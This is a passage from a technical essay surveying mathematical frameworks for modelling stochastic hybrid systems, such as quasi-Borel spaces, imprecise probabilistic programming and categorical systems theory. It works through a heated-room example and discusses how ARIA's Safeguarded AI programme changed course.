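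The most serious omission is probably parallel composition. The language lets a modeller combine programs in sequence, but ARIA also wanted to connect models side by side. In the cruise-control program, it is easy to put both cars' equations in the same instruction because only one car makes decisions. But if two heated rooms have separate thermostats that switch at different times, the modeller would have to work out which thermostat switches next, run both rooms' equations until then, and repeat.

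Earlier languages fill some of these gaps. Platzer's 2011 stochastic differential dynamic logic has true stochastic differential equations and rules for bounding probabilities, but it replaces the open choices of the original logic with random ones. A probabilistic version of hybrid CSP, a notation for parallel processes that exchange messages, combines differential equations with probability and has a proof system. Neves and colleagues find its semantics less suited to building an interpreter. They also argue that the algebraic approach behind Platzer's logics has trouble with programs that never terminate, such as a typical thermostat program.

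Zélus, by Timothy Bourke and Marc Pouzet, describes a system as components that run side by side and exchange signals. It has differential equations and can react when a quantity crosses a threshold, so "until T reaches 22" is easy to write. ProbZelus, published in 2020, adds random sampling and conditioning, which would let a thermostat estimate the temperature from a noisy sensor as it runs, but it works in discrete steps and drops the differential equations. Modest, with its open choices and parallel processes, can still describe more of the heated room than any of these languages. However, it can't draw a whole function at random, which is difficult for reasons within probability theory itself.

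### Random functions

Suppose the outdoor temperature varies unpredictably over the day. The natural model is a random function W, where W(t) is the temperature at minute t. One program would draw W, and the program for the room would take W as an input. If programs could pass functions around like numbers, a modeller could also write the thermostat once and reuse it with different heaters.

Probability theory assigns probabilities to events, which are sets of outcomes, and a model includes a choice of which sets count as events. If a program draws a function W and a number t at random and returns W(t), then "W(t) is below 5 degrees" has to be an event, or the result has no distribution. Measurable functions are the ones that ordinary probability theory can handle. Robert Aumann proved in 1961 that no choice of events on the set of all measurable functions from the real numbers to the real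 numbers guarantees that such statements about W(t) are events. The usual semantics therefore fails when a language treats these functions as values.

Heunen, Kammar and colleagues (2017), in *A Convenient Category for Higher-Order Probability Theory*, get around this by starting from random elements in place of events. Think of a single real number r as the source of all randomness. A quasi-Borel space is a set X together with the functions from r to X that count as random elements, subject to three rules:

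1. Every constant function counts.
2. If a function counts, it still counts after a measurable transformation of r.
3. If one cuts the real line into countably many measurable pieces and uses a different random element on each, the result counts.

A random function W is allowed if its value depends measurably on r and t together, as it does for W(t) = 10 + r·sin(2πt/1440). If the time t also depends on r, substituting it into the formula gives a number that depends measurably on r, so W(t) has a distribution. Aumann's theorem still holds but is no longer an obstacle, because the events for pairs of a function and a time differ from those in the standard construction. *Probabilistic Programming Semantics for Name Generation* (2020) notes that probability theory is unchanged for ordinary spaces such as the real numbers.

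Random functions also help with the draughty room. In *Semantics for the coinductive structures in stochastic processes*, Kammar, Park and Staton describe Brownian motion as the limit of a random sequence of functions, each more detailed than the last. If a program can draw a whole Brownian path B, the modeller can set Y = T − 0.2B and get Y' = 0.1(30 − Y − 0.2B(t)), an ordinary differential equation. This substitution does not work in general when the strength of the noise depends on the temperature. Kammar and colleagues construct infinite sequences of independent draws in any quasi-Borel space, but it has been an open question since 2017 whether the theory supports infinite random sequences in general. The question matters most for models whose state is a function, such as the temperature at every point of a wall.

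Ohad Kammar, at the University of Edinburgh, led one of the projects that ARIA funded under TA1.1. According to Dalrymple's programme page, the project aimed to develop quasi-Borel spaces into a "semantic universe" for random processes, define a syntax that supports type-checking and versioning, and connect with other teams' formalisms. *A Convenient Fibration for Dependently-Typed Probability Theory* (Ahman, Kammar and Møgelberg, 2026), published with this funding, achieves much of the first aim. It adds dependent types, which vary with a value, such as the type "temperature record up to minute t", which is different for each t. It also constructs the conditional expectation, the best prediction of one quantity given the observation of another, as an operation inside the theory. Under a regularity condition on what is observed, this expectation depends measurably on all of its inputs, including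 the way of observing. The theory can represent an observer's knowledge at time t as the record up to t, instead of the growing family of events that textbooks usually use.

The paper doesn't include a language for writing any of this, though Ahman and colleagues hope one will follow. The Dalrymple programme now lists Kammar's project as closed. The mathematics is at least well suited to computer-checked proofs. In *Quasi-Borel Spaces in Rocq*, Baudart formalised the core theory, including function spaces and the probability monad, in the proof checker Rocq with the help of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6.

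*Sheaf Semantics of Probabilistic Programs* (2026) offers an alternative to quasi-Borel spaces. It interprets each variable as a random variable on a background space that grows whenever the program makes a new draw. This makes independence easy to state and prove, because a fresh draw is independent of everything before it and whatever was true earlier remains true. The drawback is that the model contains maps from real numbers to real numbers that do not correspond to any ordinary measurable function. The paper leaves unbounded loops to future work, so the model can't yet interpret the heated room's `while`.

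### Unknown choices and the order of events

The remaining gap, choices without probabilities, is difficult even for a single coin. One person picks heads or tails in a way we know nothing about, and another tosses a fair coin. If the pick comes first, the probability that the two match is 1/2, since the toss is fair whatever the pick was. If the picker sees the toss first, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, since they can always match it, never match it, or do anything in between.

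In a program, the pick and the toss are two adjacent lines, and neither uses the other's variable. Their order matters under the standard semantics, even though a reader would expect to be able to swap them. This semantics takes the meaning of a program to be a convex set of distributions (a credal set), and its monad is not commutative, so one order gives 1/2 and the other gives the whole range.

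One might hope that a cleverer semantics would fix this, but Liell-Cock and Staton (2024), in *Compositional imprecise probability*, show that no semantics can satisfy all the natural requirements while keeping the relevant programs distinct. They use an example with three colours, and the argument works for the coin as well:

1. Start with the pick before the toss, where the probability of a match is 1/2.
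2. Swap the two lines, so that the toss comes first.
3. Move the pick into both branches of an `if` that tests the toss. This is a standard step when both branches begin with the same line.
4. Rename the pick in one of the branches, which should change nothing.
5. Add an unused copy of the other branch's pick to each branch and move both picks back to the top.

The program now makes two separate picks, one for heads and one for tails. The probability of a match was 1/2 and can now be anything from 0 to 1, even though each step looked harmless.

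Liell-Cock and Staton trace the problem to the program that step 3 produces, which has a pick in each branch but leaves unclear whether the branches share one unknown choice or have two. They require the programmer to name each choice. A program's meaning is then a function from the settings of its named choices to probability distributions, and its type records which names it uses. A monad with such labels is called a graded monad. If both branches use the choice a, the probability of a match is 1/2 in either order. To model a picker who reacts to the toss, the programmer writes a in one branch and b in the other, which gives the full range.

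The names are useful in the heated room too. Suppose two rooms have heaters from the same batch, with the same unknown failure rate. With one name for the shared rate, the probability that the first heater fails within the day and the second survives is between 6% and 25%. If the rates are unrelated and have separate names, the range is 3% to 48%. Liell-Cock and Staton prove in general that composing programs with names gives bounds at least as tight as composing their convex sets. They also prove that no further programs can count as equal without losing either the natural requirements or the link to convex sets, so the names are needed.

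In March 2024, Dalrymple listed open questions about this idea, including how to implement the names and whether they would help in practice. Liell-Cock and Staton (2026) answer the first question in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* with IMP, a small language inside the programming language Haskell. The Haskell compiler checks the names before the program runs. IMP represents an unknown choice as a coin whose weight w is left as a variable. In the coin example, the probability of a match is w/2 + (1 − w)/2, which equals 1/2 for every w. IMP uses the same method of calculation as existing languages for discrete probability, which suggests that adding unknown choices to such a language takes modest effort.

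The 2024 theory has no loops or functions as values, and it covers only finitely many outcomes, so it can't express the temperature of a room. Joining it to the while-language looks feasible for unknowns that are fixed once, such as the heater's failure rate, because a program with `lambda` unset already defines a function from unknown settings to distributions. An occupant who reacts to events is harder to include, because each situation in which the occupant makes a choice needs its own name. Someone who makes a yes-or-no choice after each of ten coin tosses, knowing all the tosses so far, can face 2,046 situations, and an occupant who watches a thermometer can face infinitely many.

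## One framework for many modelling languages, and the case for existing tools

Neither a general class of models nor a single programming language has yet covered ARIA's whole list, and even a successful translation into a common form can lose part of a model. Another approach leaves every model in the language its makers chose and standardises only the connections. Libkind and Myers (2025), in *Towards a double operadic theory of systems*, start from the observation that people can't agree on what a "system" is, "and they shouldn't have to". An electrical engineer, a warehouse planner and an epidemiologist each use a notion that suits their own problems, and a single replacement language would have to suit each of them about as well. With only the connections standardised, people can add a new modelling language later without changing the others.

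The framework uses category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the maps between them. To join it, a modelling language has to supply four things:

- interfaces, which contain everything about a system that other systems can affect or observe;
- systems, which can be equations, nets, automata or anything else, as long as each has an interface;
- composition patterns, which describe how to connect interfaces, and which one can reuse with different systems;
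- maps between systems, which compare one system with another, for example a detailed model with a simplified one.

Libkind and Myers call their theory "double" because it treats connecting systems and comparing them as separate operations that must be compatible. Suppose a simplified room ignores humidity and a simplified thermostat ignores its battery, and neither change affects the signals between them. Connecting the two simple models then gives a valid simplification of the connected originals, without a new proof for the whole. Earlier categorical theories usually had only part of this. Some could connect systems but not compare them, and others required every interface to have separate inputs and outputs, which is awkward for a wall that heat can cross in both directions. Libkind and Myers's theory covers systems with inputs and outputs, systems glued together at shared parts (such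 as Petri nets), and systems that share variables, which is closer to how Modelica joins components.

### A room and a thermostat as two machines

The simplest systems with inputs and outputs are Moore machines. A Moore machine has a set of states, a rule that gives an output for each state, and an update rule that gives the next state from the present state and an input. In steps of one minute, the heated room and its thermostat look like this:

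| | Room | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| State | Temperature T | On or off |
| Input | On or off | A temperature |
| Output | T | On or off |
| Update | With "on", T becomes 30 − 0.905(30 − T); with "off", it becomes 10 + 0.905(T − 10) | On at 18 degrees or below, off at 22 or above, otherwise no change |

The composition pattern has two wires, one from each machine's output to the other's input. Starting at 18 degrees with the heater on, the temperature rises to 19.14, 20.18, 21.11, 21.96 and then 22.72. While the thermostat processes the reading of 22.72, the room receives one more "on", so it reaches 23.41 before it starts to cool. The original room started to cool at exactly 22 degrees. The one-minute steps cause this difference, and shorter steps would reduce it.

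The update rule need not return a single state. In the more general machines of Capucci and Myers (2026), in *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning*, it returns whatever kind of change the modeller has chosen. Changing the monad gives three kinds of machine from the same definition. The table shows them for a heater that works now and runs for another minute, with a failure rate of 0.0005:

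| The update returns | Kind of machine | The heater a minute later |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Deterministic | Works |
| A set of states | Nondeterministic | Works or has failed |
| A probability distribution | Stochastic | Works with probability 0.9995, has failed with probability 0.0005 |

If the update returns a rate of change, the machine is a differential equation with inputs. The wiring stays the same in every case.

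To run two machines side by side, the modeller also needs a rule that combines their separate changes into one change of the pair. With sets, the rule allows every combination. With distributions, it multiplies the probabilities, which makes the machines' random events independent. If a single power surge can destroy two heaters, their failures aren't independent, so the modeller has to add the surge as a separate machine and wire it to both.

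Some conversions between the kinds are easy. A deterministic machine becomes stochastic if its next state gets probability 1, and dropping the probabilities turns a stochastic machine with finitely many outcomes into a nondeterministic one. But there is no consistent way to turn a nondeterministic machine into a stochastic one. If all options got equal probability, a heater that may work or fail would fail with probability 1/2, but splitting "failed" into an electrical and a mechanical fault would raise this to 2/3.

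### Trajectories as maps out of a clock

A trajectory is also a map between systems in this theory. The clock is a machine with states 0, 1, 2 and so on that adds one at every tick. A map from the clock to the room picks a temperature for each number and an input for each tick. The map is valid only if advancing the clock and then looking up the temperature gives the same result as looking up the temperature and then updating the room. This holds exactly when the temperatures form a trajectory, such as 18, 19.14, 20.18. For any kind of system that has a clock, a general theorem by Myers relates the trajectories of a connected system to those of its parts.

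The counting clock does not work for random machines, because a map out of it can only follow a machine whose next state is certain. In *Clock systems for stochastic and non-deterministic categorical systems theories*, Lynch, Myers and colleagues (2026) solve this for discrete time with clocks that carry their own randomness. In the simpler version, the clock's state is a list of random seeds, and each tick adds a new one. For the heater, each seed could be a number between 0 and 1, and the heater would fail in the first running minute whose seed is below 0.0005. The map then sends each list of seeds to "working" or "failed".

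The main theorem uses a clock made of a probability space and a record of what is known at each step. The maps from this clock to a stochastic machine correspond one to one with the machine's random trajectories in the textbook sense, where the next state, given everything known so far, has exactly the distribution that the update rule assigns. The inputs may depend on the past, but the wires must be deterministic, so a noisy sensor has to be a separate machine, which delays the signal by a step.

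Lynch and colleagues build a similar clock for nondeterministic machines, in which a tick can add any seed. They know of no established definition of a trajectory for these machines to compare theirs with, and they let the reader judge whether theirs is useful.

Wang (2025), in *Nondeterministic Behaviours in Double Categorical Systems Theory*, had taken a different approach, requiring a trajectory to include the joint distribution of states at different times. If a heater has a 30% chance of being broken at noon and a 30% chance at midnight, we can't tell from those two numbers whether it is the same breakdown. Wang joins the trajectories of two parts by assuming they are independent given the signals that pass between the parts.

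### Continuous time and imprecise probability

The clock theorem does not cover a continuous-time model of the draughty room with random fluctuations and an input for the heater. Lynch and colleagues write that the foundations for such systems "are not yet in place". They conjecture that the clock's state should be a path of Brownian motion up to the present, and that integrating along the path should give the state of the room.

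They also lack a treatment of imprecise probability. The monad for convex sets of distributions is missing a property that the machine construction needs, so they plan to use the named choices of Liell-Cock and Staton instead. Wang's theory can already represent such choices. A modeller can also partly represent imprecise probability by making the heater's failure rate an input and leaving it unconnected. Each permitted sequence of rates then gives an ordinary stochastic trajectory, and wiring one such input to two heaters makes them share the unknown rate. However, sound abstraction often needs maps from an exact stochastic model to one that only bounds its probabilities, and this method does not provide them.

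*Graded Monad Coalgebras for Continuous-Time Transition Systems* (Di Lavore, Forster and Román, 2026), partly funded by ARIA, supplies some of the missing theory of continuous time. It describes a system by one update for every length of time. Waiting zero minutes must change nothing, and waiting s minutes and then t minutes must have the same effect as waiting s + t minutes. Continuous-time Markov chains and Brownian motion both meet these conditions. The main example has two components that break down and get repaired independently, which gives four states. The paper shows that one can merge the two states in which exactly one component works, because no test can distinguish them. ARIA wanted users to be able to prove this kind of simplification. However, these systems have outputs but no inputs, so one cannot yet connect a thermostat to control them.

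*Dynamical Systems as Functorial Realisations of Abstract Evolution Shapes* (July 2026) presents another categorical framework with its own treatment of stochastic systems. If several such frameworks remain in use, someone will have to connect them too.

### Composing proofs

Design and analysis are two of the tasks that Myers, in *Towards a Foundation for General Systems Theory*, sets for such a theory. The other is to specify desirable behaviour and check whether a system satisfies it. Capucci and Myers do this with assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from the 1980s. For each machine, one chooses a set of safe states, an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs. Then one checks that:

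1. from a safe state, any input that meets the assumption leads to another safe state;
2. every safe state gives an output that meets the guarantee;
3. the guarantees of the connected machines imply one another's assumptions.

Suppose the room exchanges a little heat with an unheated hall next to it. In one-minute steps, the room with its thermostat stays between 16 and 24 degrees as long as the hall is between 10 and 22. The hall stays between 10 and 22 as long as the room is between 16 and 24. Each guarantee implies the other's assumption, so if both start in safe states, both remain safe.

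The modeller has to verify the room and its thermostat together, because the same rule can't separate them. Whether "on" is a safe signal depends on the current temperature, and the rule only combines a condition on the room with a condition on the thermostat.

Capucci and Myers observe that the first two checks have the same form as a machine, with one part for the update and one for the output. The operation that connects machines therefore also connects their proofs.

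They use Lyapunov functions to extend this to differential equations. A Lyapunov function is zero at an equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreases as the system evolves, which shows that the system returns towards the equilibrium. When the system has inputs, the function may rise, but the size of the inputs limits how far. For example, suppose two unheated halls exchange heat, and x and y are their temperatures above the outdoor 10 degrees. If x' = −0.12x + 0.02y and y' = −0.12y + 0.02x, then the rate of change of x² is at most −0.22x² + 0.02y², and that of y² is at most −0.22y² + 0.02x². Adding these bounds shows that the rate of change of x² + y² is at most −0.20(x² + y²), so both halls approach 10 degrees.

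The connection between the halls has used up 0.02 of the 0.22. Capucci and Myers track this with a quantity they call slack. Slacks add up as more systems are connected, and the proof works only while some decay remains. This proof would have failed if the exchange term had been 0.25. The small-gain condition that Zaker and colleagues use for stochastic hybrid systems has a similar purpose.

The Lyapunov result covers equations without noise. It did not fit the general construction in the same paper, so Capucci and Myers had to build it separately, which suggests that new kinds of certificate may also need their own constructions. They hope to extend the method to supermartingales, the kind of certificate that bounded the heater's failure probability at 51%, and leave practical implementations to later work.

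### CatColab and ARIA's change of course

Some of this mathematics is reaching users through CatColab, the Topos Institute's collaborative modelling software. According to the institute's *CatColab v0.4* (2026), users can now draw Petri nets, which are enough to show the heater's three modes and the moves between them. *CatColab v0.5* (2026) lists new analyses added in March. The software is for conceptual modelling, in which people agree on the parts of a system and how they affect one another. This is a much smaller task than certifying a controller for a stochastic hybrid system.

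ARIA has moved towards the framework approach. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview from 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said the programme had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI because general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million it had set aside for that work to the tools, and widened their scope to include software and hardware verification. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall.

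In a thesis published in May 2026, Ammann argues against building any one modelling language into the framework, because that would limit later applications. He calls instead for a "meta-ontology", a common base in which people can express, combine and refine many languages. Ammann is betting on category theory because Petri nets, hybrid automata and electronic circuits are all diagrams of objects related by rules. The base still has to handle infinite-dimensional states and unknown probabilities, so the proposal is at least as ambitious as the 2024 call.

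Fewer people now seem to be working on the common part. *Category Theorists in AI*, from February 2025, described Kammar's project as a possible host for other teams' formalisms, but that project has closed. According to *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)*, Myers was supposed to integrate all the formalisms, and ARIA then released all but a few teams from the main project to work on whatever they wanted. The new plan includes the double operadic theory and a "categorical core", software for programming with concepts from category theory.

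In August 2026, the Dalrymple programme's page still listed 15 of the 22 theory projects as active and 7 as closed. "Active" therefore probably means that a project's grant is running, not that its results will go into the common language. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a later version of the page, still describes the dissertation-length definition as the intended output. Neither version names a lead author for the definition, and the programme ends in late 2027.

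### Co-simulation and proof assistants

*Safeguarded AI Meeting*, a 2025 post about the programme, says that the toolkit mostly combines existing methods and that the novelty is in doing everything at once. Combining them may not require a new common language.

Engineers already link models from different tools through the Functional Mock-up Interface, an open standard that well over a hundred tools support. Each tool exports its model as a package with a list of inputs and outputs and, usually, compiled code. In co-simulation, a coordinating program runs each package for a short step, passes the outputs along the connections, and repeats. Nobody has to translate a model to use it. The room and thermostat in one-minute steps behave like a simple co-simulation, including the overshoot to 23.41 degrees. The standard has better ways to handle such events, and co-simulation may be enough for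 testing a controller. But simulation can't supply the proof that a gatekeeper needs, and compiled code is hard to audit or prove anything about.

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle are a more serious alternative. A user can define almost any mathematical object in them, including a stochastic hybrid system, and a small program checks every proof. Isabelle already has libraries for Markov chains and differential equations, and Lean has a large one for probability theory. The main obstacle used to be the labour of writing formal proofs, but AI systems now do much of it, as in Baudart's formalisation of quasi-Borel spaces. On this view, people could write each model directly as mathematics and leave the formal proofs to AI.

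Dalrymple's reason for cancelling the specialised AI work also gives this view some support. If general-purpose AI will learn to write models and proofs anyway, it may also learn to translate between modelling languages on demand, and then even 552 translations would not be much of an obstacle. But each translation would need a proof that it preserves meaning, which requires an exact semantics for both languages.

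Defenders of the framework can also point out that a proof assistant does not specify what a system is. If one team defines a room in Lean as a function of time and another defines a thermostat as an automaton, both definitions are exact, but someone still has to define how to connect them and prove that the connection behaves properly. Libkind and Myers offer a general way to do this, and one could write their theory as a Lean library and so use the framework and the proof assistant together.

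Ammann's own objections to current proof tools are mostly practical. The tools were designed for human users, whereas the programme calls for many AI agents to work in parallel on a shared store of models and proofs, where a change to one part triggers only the necessary checks. These are good reasons to build better infrastructure around a proof checker, but they don't show that modelling needs a new mathematical foundation.

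Another criticism applies to every approach, which is that accurate models may be harder to obtain than a language to write them in. Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in a 2024 critique of formal verification for AI safety. In the heated room example, engineers might replace each broken heater and observe ten failures in 20,000 minutes of running. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would then be about 0.00024 to 0.00092 per minute, which puts the chance of a failure within the day between 16% and 49%. That range is only slightly narrower than the original 7% to 51%, and changing the language would not narrow it further.

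Ammann accepts that trust will come to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and monitors that check whether new observations still fit the model. A modular model makes it easier to replace a part that turns out to be wrong. For scientific models of subjects such as climate and epidemics, where the causal structure is uncertain, Ammann suggests that verification may have to check consistency instead of correctness, which would be a much weaker guarantee than the gatekeeper plan called for.
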